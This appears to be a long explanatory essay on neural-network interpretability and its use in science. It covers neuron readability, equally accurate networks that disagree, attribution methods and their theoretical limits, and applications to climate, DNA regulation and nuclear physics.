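In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, argues that most neurons are readable and that researchers misread the famous examples. Cammarata, who named microscope AI and helped make the case for superposition, says he was wrong, but he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

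In his account, unit 55 responds to a V shape. The Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *推翻一切！* ("Overturn everything!", 2026), lists more of his evidence. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped water jets of fireboats all raise the unit's output, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. The older interpretation relied partly on pictures that an algorithm had generated to maximize the unit's output. These pictures tended to include whiskers and fur that had little to do with the unit's role, because InceptionV1 had been fitted to so many photographs of cats and dogs. If this is right, the unit responds to a single feature and had been wrongly described as a mixture.

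Leiphone also describes a direct test of superposition. Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons then responded to a broader version of one feature, not to the mix of unrelated features expected under superposition. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each responded to curves at a different angle. This is good evidence against superposition in that layer, but early layers encode simple shapes, and the result might be different where a network encodes thousands of kinds of object.

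In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. (A neuron has two poles because strongly positive and strongly negative outputs can have different roles.) About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools account for some of the difference, but the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron he describes first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. He counts this as reasonable growth, but a stricter judge might count two jobs.

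In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in ways that depend less on such judgements. They worked with one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs they studied to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model, given only the description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so even a vague description such as "mentions American states" would do well. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description. Where the neuron fired strongly, the simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

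Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron would look clearly polysemantic. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

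There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference of the kind that halved the readings above. She expects it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to, because saving space matters more there. So a network could have readable neurons even if the representations passed between its layers are in superposition.

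According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported two objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That figure does not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because one can label a neuron without knowing how it works with the others.

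Labelling every neuron well wouldn't give an explanation that anybody could take in, because a large model can need too many neurons for each word of a text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) if the error may rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the companion paper. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons.

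On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how models work. It now prefers work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team changed its priorities partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and partly because there is a growing need to find out why models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

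These reasons would hold even if Cammarata is right about single neurons. There is fairly good evidence that many neurons have a role that can be described in a sentence, at least when they fire strongly, but much less that these descriptions will add up to an account of the whole network. The descriptions also need to be checked against an untrained network, because many standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which careless statistics produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Descriptions that predict when a neuron will fire are less prone to this mistake than descriptions that merely sound right.

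### Equally accurate networks that disagree

Even if every neuron in Laura's network had a clear label, fitting the network again from different random starting weights might give her different neurons with equally clear labels. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He once fitted a small network 100 times to simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions. They had about the same error on test data, but the inputs mattered in different ways in each.

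The error of such networks limits how much their predictions can differ. A network's expected squared error is the Bayes error plus its average squared distance from the optimal predictor. If two networks each exceed the Bayes error by $\varepsilon$, the average squared difference between their predictions can be anything from 0 to $4\varepsilon$. Laura's network has an error of 8.9. If the Bayes error were 7.9, a second network with the same error could typically differ from hers by up to 2 grade points. Two networks with errors close to the Bayes error would have to agree closely on average for the kinds of pupil in the data, but they could differ by any amount for pupils unlike those in the data.

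In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a fitting procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, suppose that in a simple model of an epidemic, each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and stays infectious for 10 days on average. Early on, infections then grow at a rate of 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2 a day. If people infect 0.4 others a day but stay infectious for only 5 days, the rate is 0.4 − 1/5, which is also 0.2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But in the first version, each person infects three others in total, and about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak. In the second, each person infects two others, and about 15% would be infected at the peak.

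In their main experiment with images, they fitted 50 networks of the same design to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance events during fitting. On ordinary test photographs, their average accuracy was about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Nobody could have predicted from the ordinary test which of the 50 would do best on pixelated images. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions, by contrast, the networks did badly but the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. Larger networks first trained on about 300 million other images reached 56% on the pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

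Later results are somewhat more encouraging for very large networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of vision models by checking which images each one represents as similar. Models that were good at more tasks had representations that were more alike. They suggest that large networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. Another explanation is that developers train them in similar ways on similar data, in which case the networks could also share mistakes. The comparison also doesn't show whether single units match, because two networks can represent the same images as similar using very different units.

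### The limits on recovering true factors

Agreement between networks would not settle which quantities nature itself uses. Suppose a botanist trains a network on photographs of leaves, without any labels, and hopes that it will find the separate factors by which leaves vary. Let the true factors be length $z_1$ and width $z_2$. Assume, unrealistically, that they are independent of each other and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other quantities:

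$$u = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $u$ is the overall size of a leaf and $v$ is how elongated it is. They too have variance 1, and their covariance is $(\mathrm{Var}(z_1)-\mathrm{Var}(z_2))/2 = 0$, which for normal distributions like these means they are independent. A leaf's length and width determine its size and elongation, and vice versa. So a network that encodes one pair can fit the photographs exactly as well as a network that encodes the other, and more photographs won't distinguish between them.

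Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The trick also works for independent factors with other continuous distributions, because one can transform each factor to have a normal distribution, mix the factors as above, and transform the results back. So without further assumptions about the data and the model, no method can recover the true factors from unlabelled data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with known factors. A method's random seed and settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

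A network may still find the true factors despite the theorem, because every design has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others, and that bias may happen to suit the problem. Extra information can also help. In a 2020 follow-up, Locatello and others used pairs of images that differed in only some of the factors, which was enough to separate the factors under suitable assumptions. The botanist could do something similar by comparing plants before and after a mutation. If the mutation changes the length of the leaves but not their width, that is evidence that length and width are the quantities the plant controls separately.

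Readable neurons would not replace that experiment. A botanist could easily read either network, since "length", "width", "size" and "elongation" are all good labels. But readable neurons would make it easier to list candidates, because researchers could take them directly from the network, without training a second one and worrying about its errors too. Most of the evidence for readability, however, comes from photographs and text, where a person or a language model can recognise what excites a neuron. In a network trained on cells, the examples that excite a neuron most may have nothing in common that anyone can name. A neuron can also be readable because it responds to something trivial, such as the label that one hospital prints on its X-ray images.

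Many scientific questions can be answered without looking inside the network. Laura can raise a pupil's Portuguese grade from 12 to 13 in each of the four toy networks and record the prediction. The prediction rises by 0.8 in all four, including the one where the incoming weights are negative.

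## Measuring how a network's output depends on its inputs

Changing an input and recording the new prediction works for any model that a computer can run, and most methods for describing networks build on this idea. They differ mainly in how far they move an input and how they treat the other inputs, so two methods can produce very different results for the same network even when both are correct.

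### Slopes and contributions

The simplest measure is the gradient, which is the slope of the prediction $f$ with respect to one input while the others stay fixed:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

In a linear regression, the gradient is the coefficient and is the same for every pupil. In the toy network that predicts maths grades from Portuguese grades, the gradient is 0.8 for a pupil with 12 in Portuguese and 0 for a pupil with 18, since the predicted maths grade stays constant once the Portuguese grade is above 17. The zero is correct because another point in Portuguese would not change the second pupil's prediction. But the Portuguese grade still matters to that pupil's predicted 14.2, since the network predicts only 7 for a pupil with 8 in Portuguese.

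Attribution methods give each input a score for its contribution to that difference. The analyst chooses a reference input, called the baseline $\bar x$, and divides the gap between the two predictions among the inputs. Integrated gradients does this by moving from the baseline to the actual case in a straight line and averaging the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j-\bar x_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

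With a baseline of 8, the pupil with 18 is ten points away. The slope is 0.8 for the first nine points and 0 for the last, so the average slope is 0.72. Multiplying this by ten gives a score of 7.2, which equals the difference between 14.2 and 7.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The analyst starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

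$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\binom{p-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the number of inputs, $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so programs such as SHAP only approximate the result.

Suppose a plant grows as much as the scarcer of water and nitrogen allows, so that $f=\min(\text{water},\text{nitrogen})$, and suppose a network has learned this rule exactly. A plant that gets 2 units of water and 4 of nitrogen grows by 2. With a baseline of no water and no nitrogen, the scores are:

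| Method | Water | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 |

Water is always scarcer on the straight line from the baseline, so integrated gradients attributes all the growth to water. The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Neither input has any effect without the other, so whichever is added first gets 0 and the second gets 2, and each input averages 1. Both methods divide the full growth of 2, and both divisions are defensible, but adding more nitrogen would not increase growth, even though nitrogen's Shapley value is 1.

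### Impossible pupils

These scores describe one case at a time. Partial dependence describes a whole population, by setting one input to the same value for everybody, leaving the other inputs alone and averaging the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}(x_p) = E_{X_{-p}}\big[\hat m(x_p, X_{-p})\big]$$

In Laura's case, $\hat m$ is her fitted network, $x_p$ is a Portuguese grade and $X_{-p}$ is all the other inputs. If these include last term's Portuguese grade, the calculation will assign a current grade of 18 to pupils who got 5 the term before. Such pupils hardly exist, so equally accurate networks may make completely different predictions for them.

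Conditional partial dependence avoids this by averaging only over pupils who really have the grade in question:

$$\mathrm{cPD}(x_p) = E\big[\hat m(X)\mid X_p=x_p\big]$$

The two versions can differ even for linear models. Suppose one model multiplies this term's and last term's Portuguese grades by 0.4 each, and another multiplies this term's by 0.78 and ignores last term's. If the two grades have the same spread and a correlation of 0.95, the models predict almost equally well. The ordinary curve for this term's grade rises by 0.4 per point in the first model and by 0.78 in the second. The conditional curve rises by 0.78 in both. In the first model, this is because pupils with one more point this term had 0.95 points more last term on average, and 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.78.

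The conditional curve can also mislead. In the model that ignores last term's grade, the curve for that grade still rises by 0.74 per point. This would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model uses the grade, but it is roughly the right answer for a scientist who wants to know how the grade relates to maths. Shapley values involve the same choice, because the analyst can fill in the missing inputs with or without regard to the known ones. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer the conditional versions for learning about the world, because the alternatives depend on cases that may never occur.

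### Five steps from a question to an error band

Freiesleben and colleagues propose starting with a question about the phenomenon and deriving the method from it, rather than picking a popular method and interpreting its result afterwards. In their example, Laura begins the five-step procedure by writing her question, what the average maths grade $Y$ is for each Portuguese grade $X_p$, as the formula $E[Y\mid X_p]$.

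She then checks that a perfect model could answer the question. The optimal predictor, $m(X)=E[Y\mid X]$, uses all the inputs, but she can average the others out:

$$E[Y\mid X_p] = E\big[\,E[Y\mid X]\,\big|\,X_p\big] = E\big[m(X)\mid X_p\big]$$

For example, suppose 60% of the pupils with 12 in Portuguese have educated parents. These pupils average 11 in maths, and the rest average 9. The average maths grade for everyone with 12 in Portuguese is then 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 9 = 10.2. The perfect model gives Laura the 11 and the 9, but she also needs the 60%, a fact about the pupils that the model doesn't contain.

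In the third step, she replaces the perfect $m$ with her fitted $\hat m$, which gives the conditional partial dependence curve. Freiesleben and colleagues require this replacement to be continuous, meaning that a model close to the optimal one must yield an answer close to the true one. Because the curve averages the network's predictions, its squared error, averaged over the pupils, cannot exceed the average squared distance between the network and the optimal predictor. If the network's error of 8.9 were one unit above the Bayes error, the curve would typically be off by no more than one grade point.

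Fourth, she estimates the curve from the pupils she has. For each Portuguese grade $i$, she averages the network's predictions over the $n_i$ pupils with that grade:

$$\hat g(i) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{x:\,x_p=i}\hat m(x)$$

Some grades have very few pupils, so she adds six copies of each pupil, with the Portuguese grade shifted up or down by one, two or three points. She justifies this by arguing that performance varies from day to day and that teachers mark inconsistently. A shift of one point seems harmless, but a shift of three starts to bring back the unrealistic pupils that the conditional curve was supposed to avoid.

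The last step is to quantify the error. Let $g(m)$ be the true curve at some grade and $g(\hat m)$ the curve from a fitted network. Over many possible datasets, the expected squared model error is

$$E\big[(g(m)-g(\hat m))^2\big] = \big(g(m)-E[g(\hat m)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[g(\hat m)]$$

Laura's error band covers the variance and the uncertainty from averaging over a limited number of pupils. It leaves out the squared bias, the first term on the right. The band is therefore right only if networks fitted to many fresh datasets would average out to the optimal predictor, which nobody can test without knowing that predictor. This may not hold if, for example, average maths grades jumped at the pass mark, because a fitting method that prefers smooth curves might round off the jump every time. The networks would then all give similar curves, and the band would be narrow but in the wrong place.

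Laura could have avoided most of this trouble by averaging the recorded maths grades of pupils with each Portuguese grade, which estimates the same quantity without a network. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves advise against their procedure when a more direct calculation is more reliable. A network is most useful when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are expensive to measure or lie in the future, because it can predict the missing outcomes. Freiesleben and colleagues list eight types of question that the procedure could answer, but found no existing method for two of them, such as under what realistic conditions a given outcome should occur.

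### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the network

Researchers usually show how a network's output depends on an image with a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its gradient or attribution. For years, they judged these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that don't depend on looks. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing it had learned is left. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and fits a new network, which can only memorise the wrong answers. If the map stays the same in either test, it can't describe what the original network had learned.

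Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which measures gradients at a late layer and produces a coarse map. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures hardly changed when the weights were random. It computes gradients backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at each unit, which makes the pictures crisp and attractive. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any learning.

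Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, the map still showed a recognisable bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signed correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so if the baseline is a black image, the picture remains visible in the map whatever the network does. An analyst who looks only at the outline could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

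*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of such tests depends on the images. It used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and the map looked different from that of a random network. This is a good reason not to discard a method because of one failed test. But passing isn't strong evidence for a method either, since random noise generated from the weights would also change whenever the weights did.

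### Why contributions do not reveal slopes

Integrated gradients and SHAP are popular in large part because they are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction at the baseline. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that these properties make the scores unreliable for determining how the prediction changes when an input changes a little, which people often use them to do.

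The reason is easiest to see with one input, where completeness fixes the score at

$$f(x) - E[f(\bar X)]$$

with $\bar X$ drawn from the baseline cases. The slope at $x$ does not appear in this expression. In the toy network, the pupil with 18 in Portuguese gets a score of 7.2 although another point would change nothing. A different network could predict the same grades at 8 and 18 but slope downwards at 18, and the pupil would still get 7.2. A score of zero is no safer. If the average baseline prediction is 10.2, a pupil with 12 gets zero, right where each extra point adds 0.8.

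To state the general result, let an analyst use the scores to decide between two descriptions of a network near some case, such as "rises with this input" and "falls with it". Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling network and specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the worst network of its kind. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

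An analyst who ignores the network and tosses a coin scores exactly 1. The theorem assumes that at least some baseline cases lie away from the case in question, and that the networks are flexible enough for their outputs to bend between the two. Ordinary deep networks easily meet the second condition.

The theorem concerns the worst network, so the methods might work better on real ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on nearly every task. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better with tables, but every method was close to chance with images. The problem the theorem describes therefore also occurs in practice. They mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign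 that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment, which does not follow.

Their remedy is to change the input and run the network again, many times if necessary. For instance, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a network responds to any of ten pixels, with more than a 90% chance of finding a real dependence and no false alarms, provided there is a known limit to how fast the prediction can change. The drawback is that the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together.

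*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also proves that scores for groups of inputs can succeed where scores for single inputs fail. In the plant example, a group score would credit water and nitrogen jointly with the 2 units of growth, without having to divide the growth between them.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

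Climate scientists use attribution to find out which parts of the ocean a network relies on to predict regional weather. They can't check the maps against the truth, because nobody knows it, so Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built an artificial climate. They generated a million maps of sea temperature, each with values for 458 locations that varied together as in real observations. The outcome was a sum of 458 separate functions:

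$$y = C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each function consists of straight pieces joined at five points and equals zero at the normal temperature. So the true contribution of location $i$, compared with a normal ocean, is $C_i(x_i)$. A network fitted to 900,000 of the maps explained 99% of the variance in the remaining maps, and a linear regression explained 65%.

The average correlation with the true contributions was almost zero for gradients and about 0.8 for integrated gradients. Two simpler methods also reached about 0.8. One multiplies each input by its gradient, and the other sets each input to zero and records the change in output. The linear model's contributions reached only about 0.55, which supports Breiman's view that a more accurate model is a better source of information about nature. But even a network with almost perfect predictions did not give perfect contributions.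 One likely reason is that neighbouring temperatures are so similar that the network can rely on the wrong one with little loss of accuracy.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Bilodeau and colleagues, who found integrated gradients close to useless and gradients sometimes good, because the two groups compared the scores with different quantities. Mamalakis and colleagues used contributions relative to a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues used the effects of small changes. In the artificial climate, slopes and contributions were almost unrelated, so no single set of scores could have matched both. The artificial climate also has no interactions between locations. If it had contained something like the plant's $\min$ rule, there would have been no single correct way to divide the outcome among the locations.

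In a second benchmark, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, gave a network pictures of square and circular frames and fitted it to predict which shape covered more pixels. It was right more than 99% of the time. In the examples they examined, integrated gradients and an approximate Shapley method had correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 with the truth. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. One version of it had the highest correlations, 0.8 to 0.9. Another version, which uses only positive signals, had correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 because it gave the squares and the circles the same sign.

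They also subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed exactly the same. This is like switching from one temperature scale to another, so it should not change the scores. But the pixels of the frames were now zero, and several methods multiply by the input, so those methods scored only the outline of each frame and not its body. An analyst can easily mistake such an effect of the choice of units for a discovery. With integrated gradients, the analyst can avoid this by subtracting 1 from the baseline too.

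Mamalakis and colleagues also tried the methods on a network that counted atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of water vapour, in simulated weather maps. The network was right 62% of the time. The methods disagreed again, and several of the maps they produced were too noisy to interpret. Choosing the map that matched a meteorologist's expectations would have been circular, because the purpose was to find out what the network had learned.

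### Reading DNA one letter at a time

DNA suits these methods much better than images do. Each input is one of four letters at a known position, so an analyst can rerun the network with each of the three alternatives at every position. For a sequence of 1,000 letters, that takes 3,000 runs. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* calls this technique in-silico mutagenesis, and measures a letter's importance by the largest change in the prediction when that letter is replaced. A single letter is also meaningful to a biologist, who can make the same change in a living cell to test the prediction.

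Most of this work concerns transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each recognises a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif, but many copies of a motif in the genome have no protein attached. Whether a protein binds depends partly on the surrounding sequence, and biologists want to know how.

In 2021, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues published BPNet, a network that predicts, letter by letter, where such proteins bind. They fitted it to binding measurements for four of these proteins, including Nanog and Sox2, in mouse embryonic stem cells. Attribution scores pick out the letters that matter for a prediction, and another program groups recurring stretches of high-scoring letters into motifs. Researchers can then place two motifs in an artificial sequence, vary the distance between them and see how the predicted binding changes.

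The most striking result was that Nanog preferentially binds motifs spaced at regular distances. DNA is a spiral that makes a full turn about every ten and a half letters, and at these distances the motifs lie on the same side of it. Julia Zeitlinger, one of the project's leaders, told Lab Manager that experiments had long suggested that such regularity sometimes exists, but the exact circumstances had been elusive. The network also indicated that one protein often helps another bind more than it is helped in return.

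Avsec and colleagues tested their findings by changing single letters in the DNA of cells with the editing tool CRISPR, and the results confirmed the one-sided cooperation. The experiment tests the regular spacing less directly, since changing a letter can disable a motif but doesn't move its neighbours. *MEPP* (2022) supports the spacing by correlating the positions of motifs with measured binding. In more than three million stretches of mouse DNA, Sox2 motifs around Nanog motifs showed a pattern that repeated about every ten letters. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to BPNet.

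### Where a motif has its effect

Ordinary attribution gives each letter one score for its effect on a whole stretch of predictions. If a motif raises the signal by 2 on either side and lowers it by 4 in the middle, the total is zero and the motif may go unnoticed. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, solve this problem with a method called PISA, developed mainly at the Stowers Institute in Kansas City. It calculates a separate, approximate Shapley value $P_{i\to j}$ for the effect of the letter at position $i$ on the prediction at position $j$. For each position in the output, the scores add up to the difference from a reference:

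$$\sum_i P_{i\to j} = f_j(x) - f_j(\text{reference})$$

The reference comes from shuffled versions of the same sequence. According to the documentation of the software, BPReveal, the scores are on a natural log scale, so a score of 0.69 corresponds to doubling the signal and −0.69 to halving it.

In fruit fly embryos, the method revealed a motif of repeated C's and A's with this kind of mixed effect. The motif makes the DNA less accessible to proteins over about 50 letters and slightly more accessible on either side, so at one well-known site it did not show up in the ordinary scores. When McAnany and colleagues replaced 712 copies of the motif with random letters and reran the network, the dips in predicted accessibility flattened, but the total predicted signal barely changed.

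PISA also shows how far an effect extends. In the mouse data, the joint motif for the proteins Oct4 and Sox2 affects predicted binding over about 150 letters, whereas the Nanog motif acts only locally. Cells keep much of their DNA wound around spools of protein called nucleosomes, each holding roughly 150 letters. The result fits what biologists already believed, that Oct4 and Sox2 can clear nucleosomes away and that Nanog depends on them to do so.

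McAnany and colleagues tested their understanding of nucleosomes more rigorously in yeast. They fitted a network to measurements of nucleosome positions, after correcting for the preferences of the enzyme used to cut the DNA. They then used a search program to look for up to three letter changes that would uncover a binding site hidden by a nucleosome. In one solution, two of the changes created a motif for another protein, Abf1, next to the site. When they made the changes in living yeast, the nucleosome moved aside as predicted. One of two further designs also worked, but in the other the network wrongly predicted a stable nucleosome. Three designs are too few to estimate a success rate, but changing the DNA and getting the predicted result is much better evidence than a plausible map.

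Other groups have used similar networks to study how motifs combine. The network in *ChromBPNet* (2025) needs only a fairly small set of motifs to predict DNA accessibility well. The combined effect of one pair, FOS and TEAD, is larger than the sum of their separate effects, but only at particular distances and orientations. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) finds significant cooperation in 67 of the 138 motif combinations it covers. For the protein p53, the arrangement predicted to be best matched the one biologists already knew, which is a useful check on the predictions for less familiar combinations.

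*MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026) fits one network to normal human immune cells and another to cells without the protein MORC3. The researchers inserted between 1 and 35 copies of a motif into background sequences, and large clusters reduced the predicted accessibility only in the network for normal cells. Laura's curve could not show the effect of an intervention, but here the researchers removed the protein themselves before collecting the data. A difference between the networks can therefore reflect an effect of MORC3, as long as it is larger than the differences from fitting the same network twice.

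We can find that a stretch of DNA matters without learning how the cell uses it. In fruit flies, motifs for a protein called Zelda increase a chemical mark on nucleosomes up to about a thousand letters away on either side. McAnany and colleagues think that Zelda attracts the enzyme that adds the mark, but Zelda also opens up the DNA, and that alone might let the enzyme in. Their network takes only the DNA sequence as input, so it would make the same predictions in either case.

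## Looking for scientific concepts in a network's representations

Changing a network's inputs shows what its predictions depend on, but not which quantities it computes to make them. To identify those quantities, researchers examine the network's representations. They hope to find patterns that match scientific concepts, including some that no scientist has thought of yet.

### Components, probes and sparse features

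A representation can contain thousands of numbers, too many to plot. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which cases differ most. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, define the first component as the direction with the largest variance. The second is the direction perpendicular to it with the largest remaining variance, and so on. The same components also give the best compressed copy of the data. As Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, the method minimises

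$$\|\tilde H - ZW\|^2$$

Here $\tilde H$ has one row per case, with the average row subtracted. The rows of $W$ are the chosen directions, and $Z$ holds each case's position along them. The calculation does not use the network's output, so a component with a large variance may not affect the prediction.

A probe is a simple model, often a linear regression, that predicts a known quantity from a network's representation. If a probe can predict a pupil's age from a hidden layer of Laura's network, the layer contains information about age, but the network may not use that information. For example, if one number in the layer equals the pupil's age and all its outgoing weights are zero, the probe will be perfect even though that number has no effect on the predicted grade. A probe may also succeed on an untrained network because the inputs contain the answer.

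A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a second network, which rewrites a representation $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has a direction $d_j$ and a strength $z_j$, which is zero for most features at any one time. The standard objective, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is to minimise

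$$E\big[\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

The first part is the error of the copy. The second is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths. A popular variant, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

The network that stored three features in two numbers used the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When the first two features are present, the representation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 reproduce it exactly, but so do 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of all three pairs cancel. The penalty is 2 for the correct strengths and 5 for the others, so training the autoencoder favours the correct ones. But if the autoencoder has a spare feature, that feature can represent the combination (0.5, 0.87) directly, with a strength of 1 and a penalty of 1. The objective favours short descriptions, and the shortest may not list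 the quantities the network works with.

All three methods can show that information is present in a representation. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the representation, for example by setting one feature to zero, and then run the remaining layers. A large change can push the representation to values that never occur in practice, and researchers may then learn little about how the network normally works.

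### A network trained on atomic nuclei

Nuclear physics is a good place to try these methods, because physicists already have a formula that explains most of the data. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks on 3,363 nuclei, each identified only by its number of protons $Z$ and neutrons $N$. The networks predicted up to ten quantities, including the binding energy, which is the energy needed to break a nucleus apart. The standard formula for it dates from 1935 and treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With $A = N + Z$, it is

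$$E_B = a_VA - a_SA^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z^2-Z}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z)$$

The first term grows with the volume of the drop. The second corrects for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third for the electrical repulsion between protons. The fourth lowers the energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. The last, the pairing term, is positive if both numbers are even, negative if both are odd and zero otherwise.

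The networks received $Z$ and $N$ as labels rather than quantities. Each number had its own list of adjustable values, called its embedding, and the inputs did not encode that 50 lies between 49 and 51. Kitouni and colleagues plotted the trained proton embeddings along their leading principal components. The numbers lay in order along a helix, and another component separated the even numbers from the odd ones.

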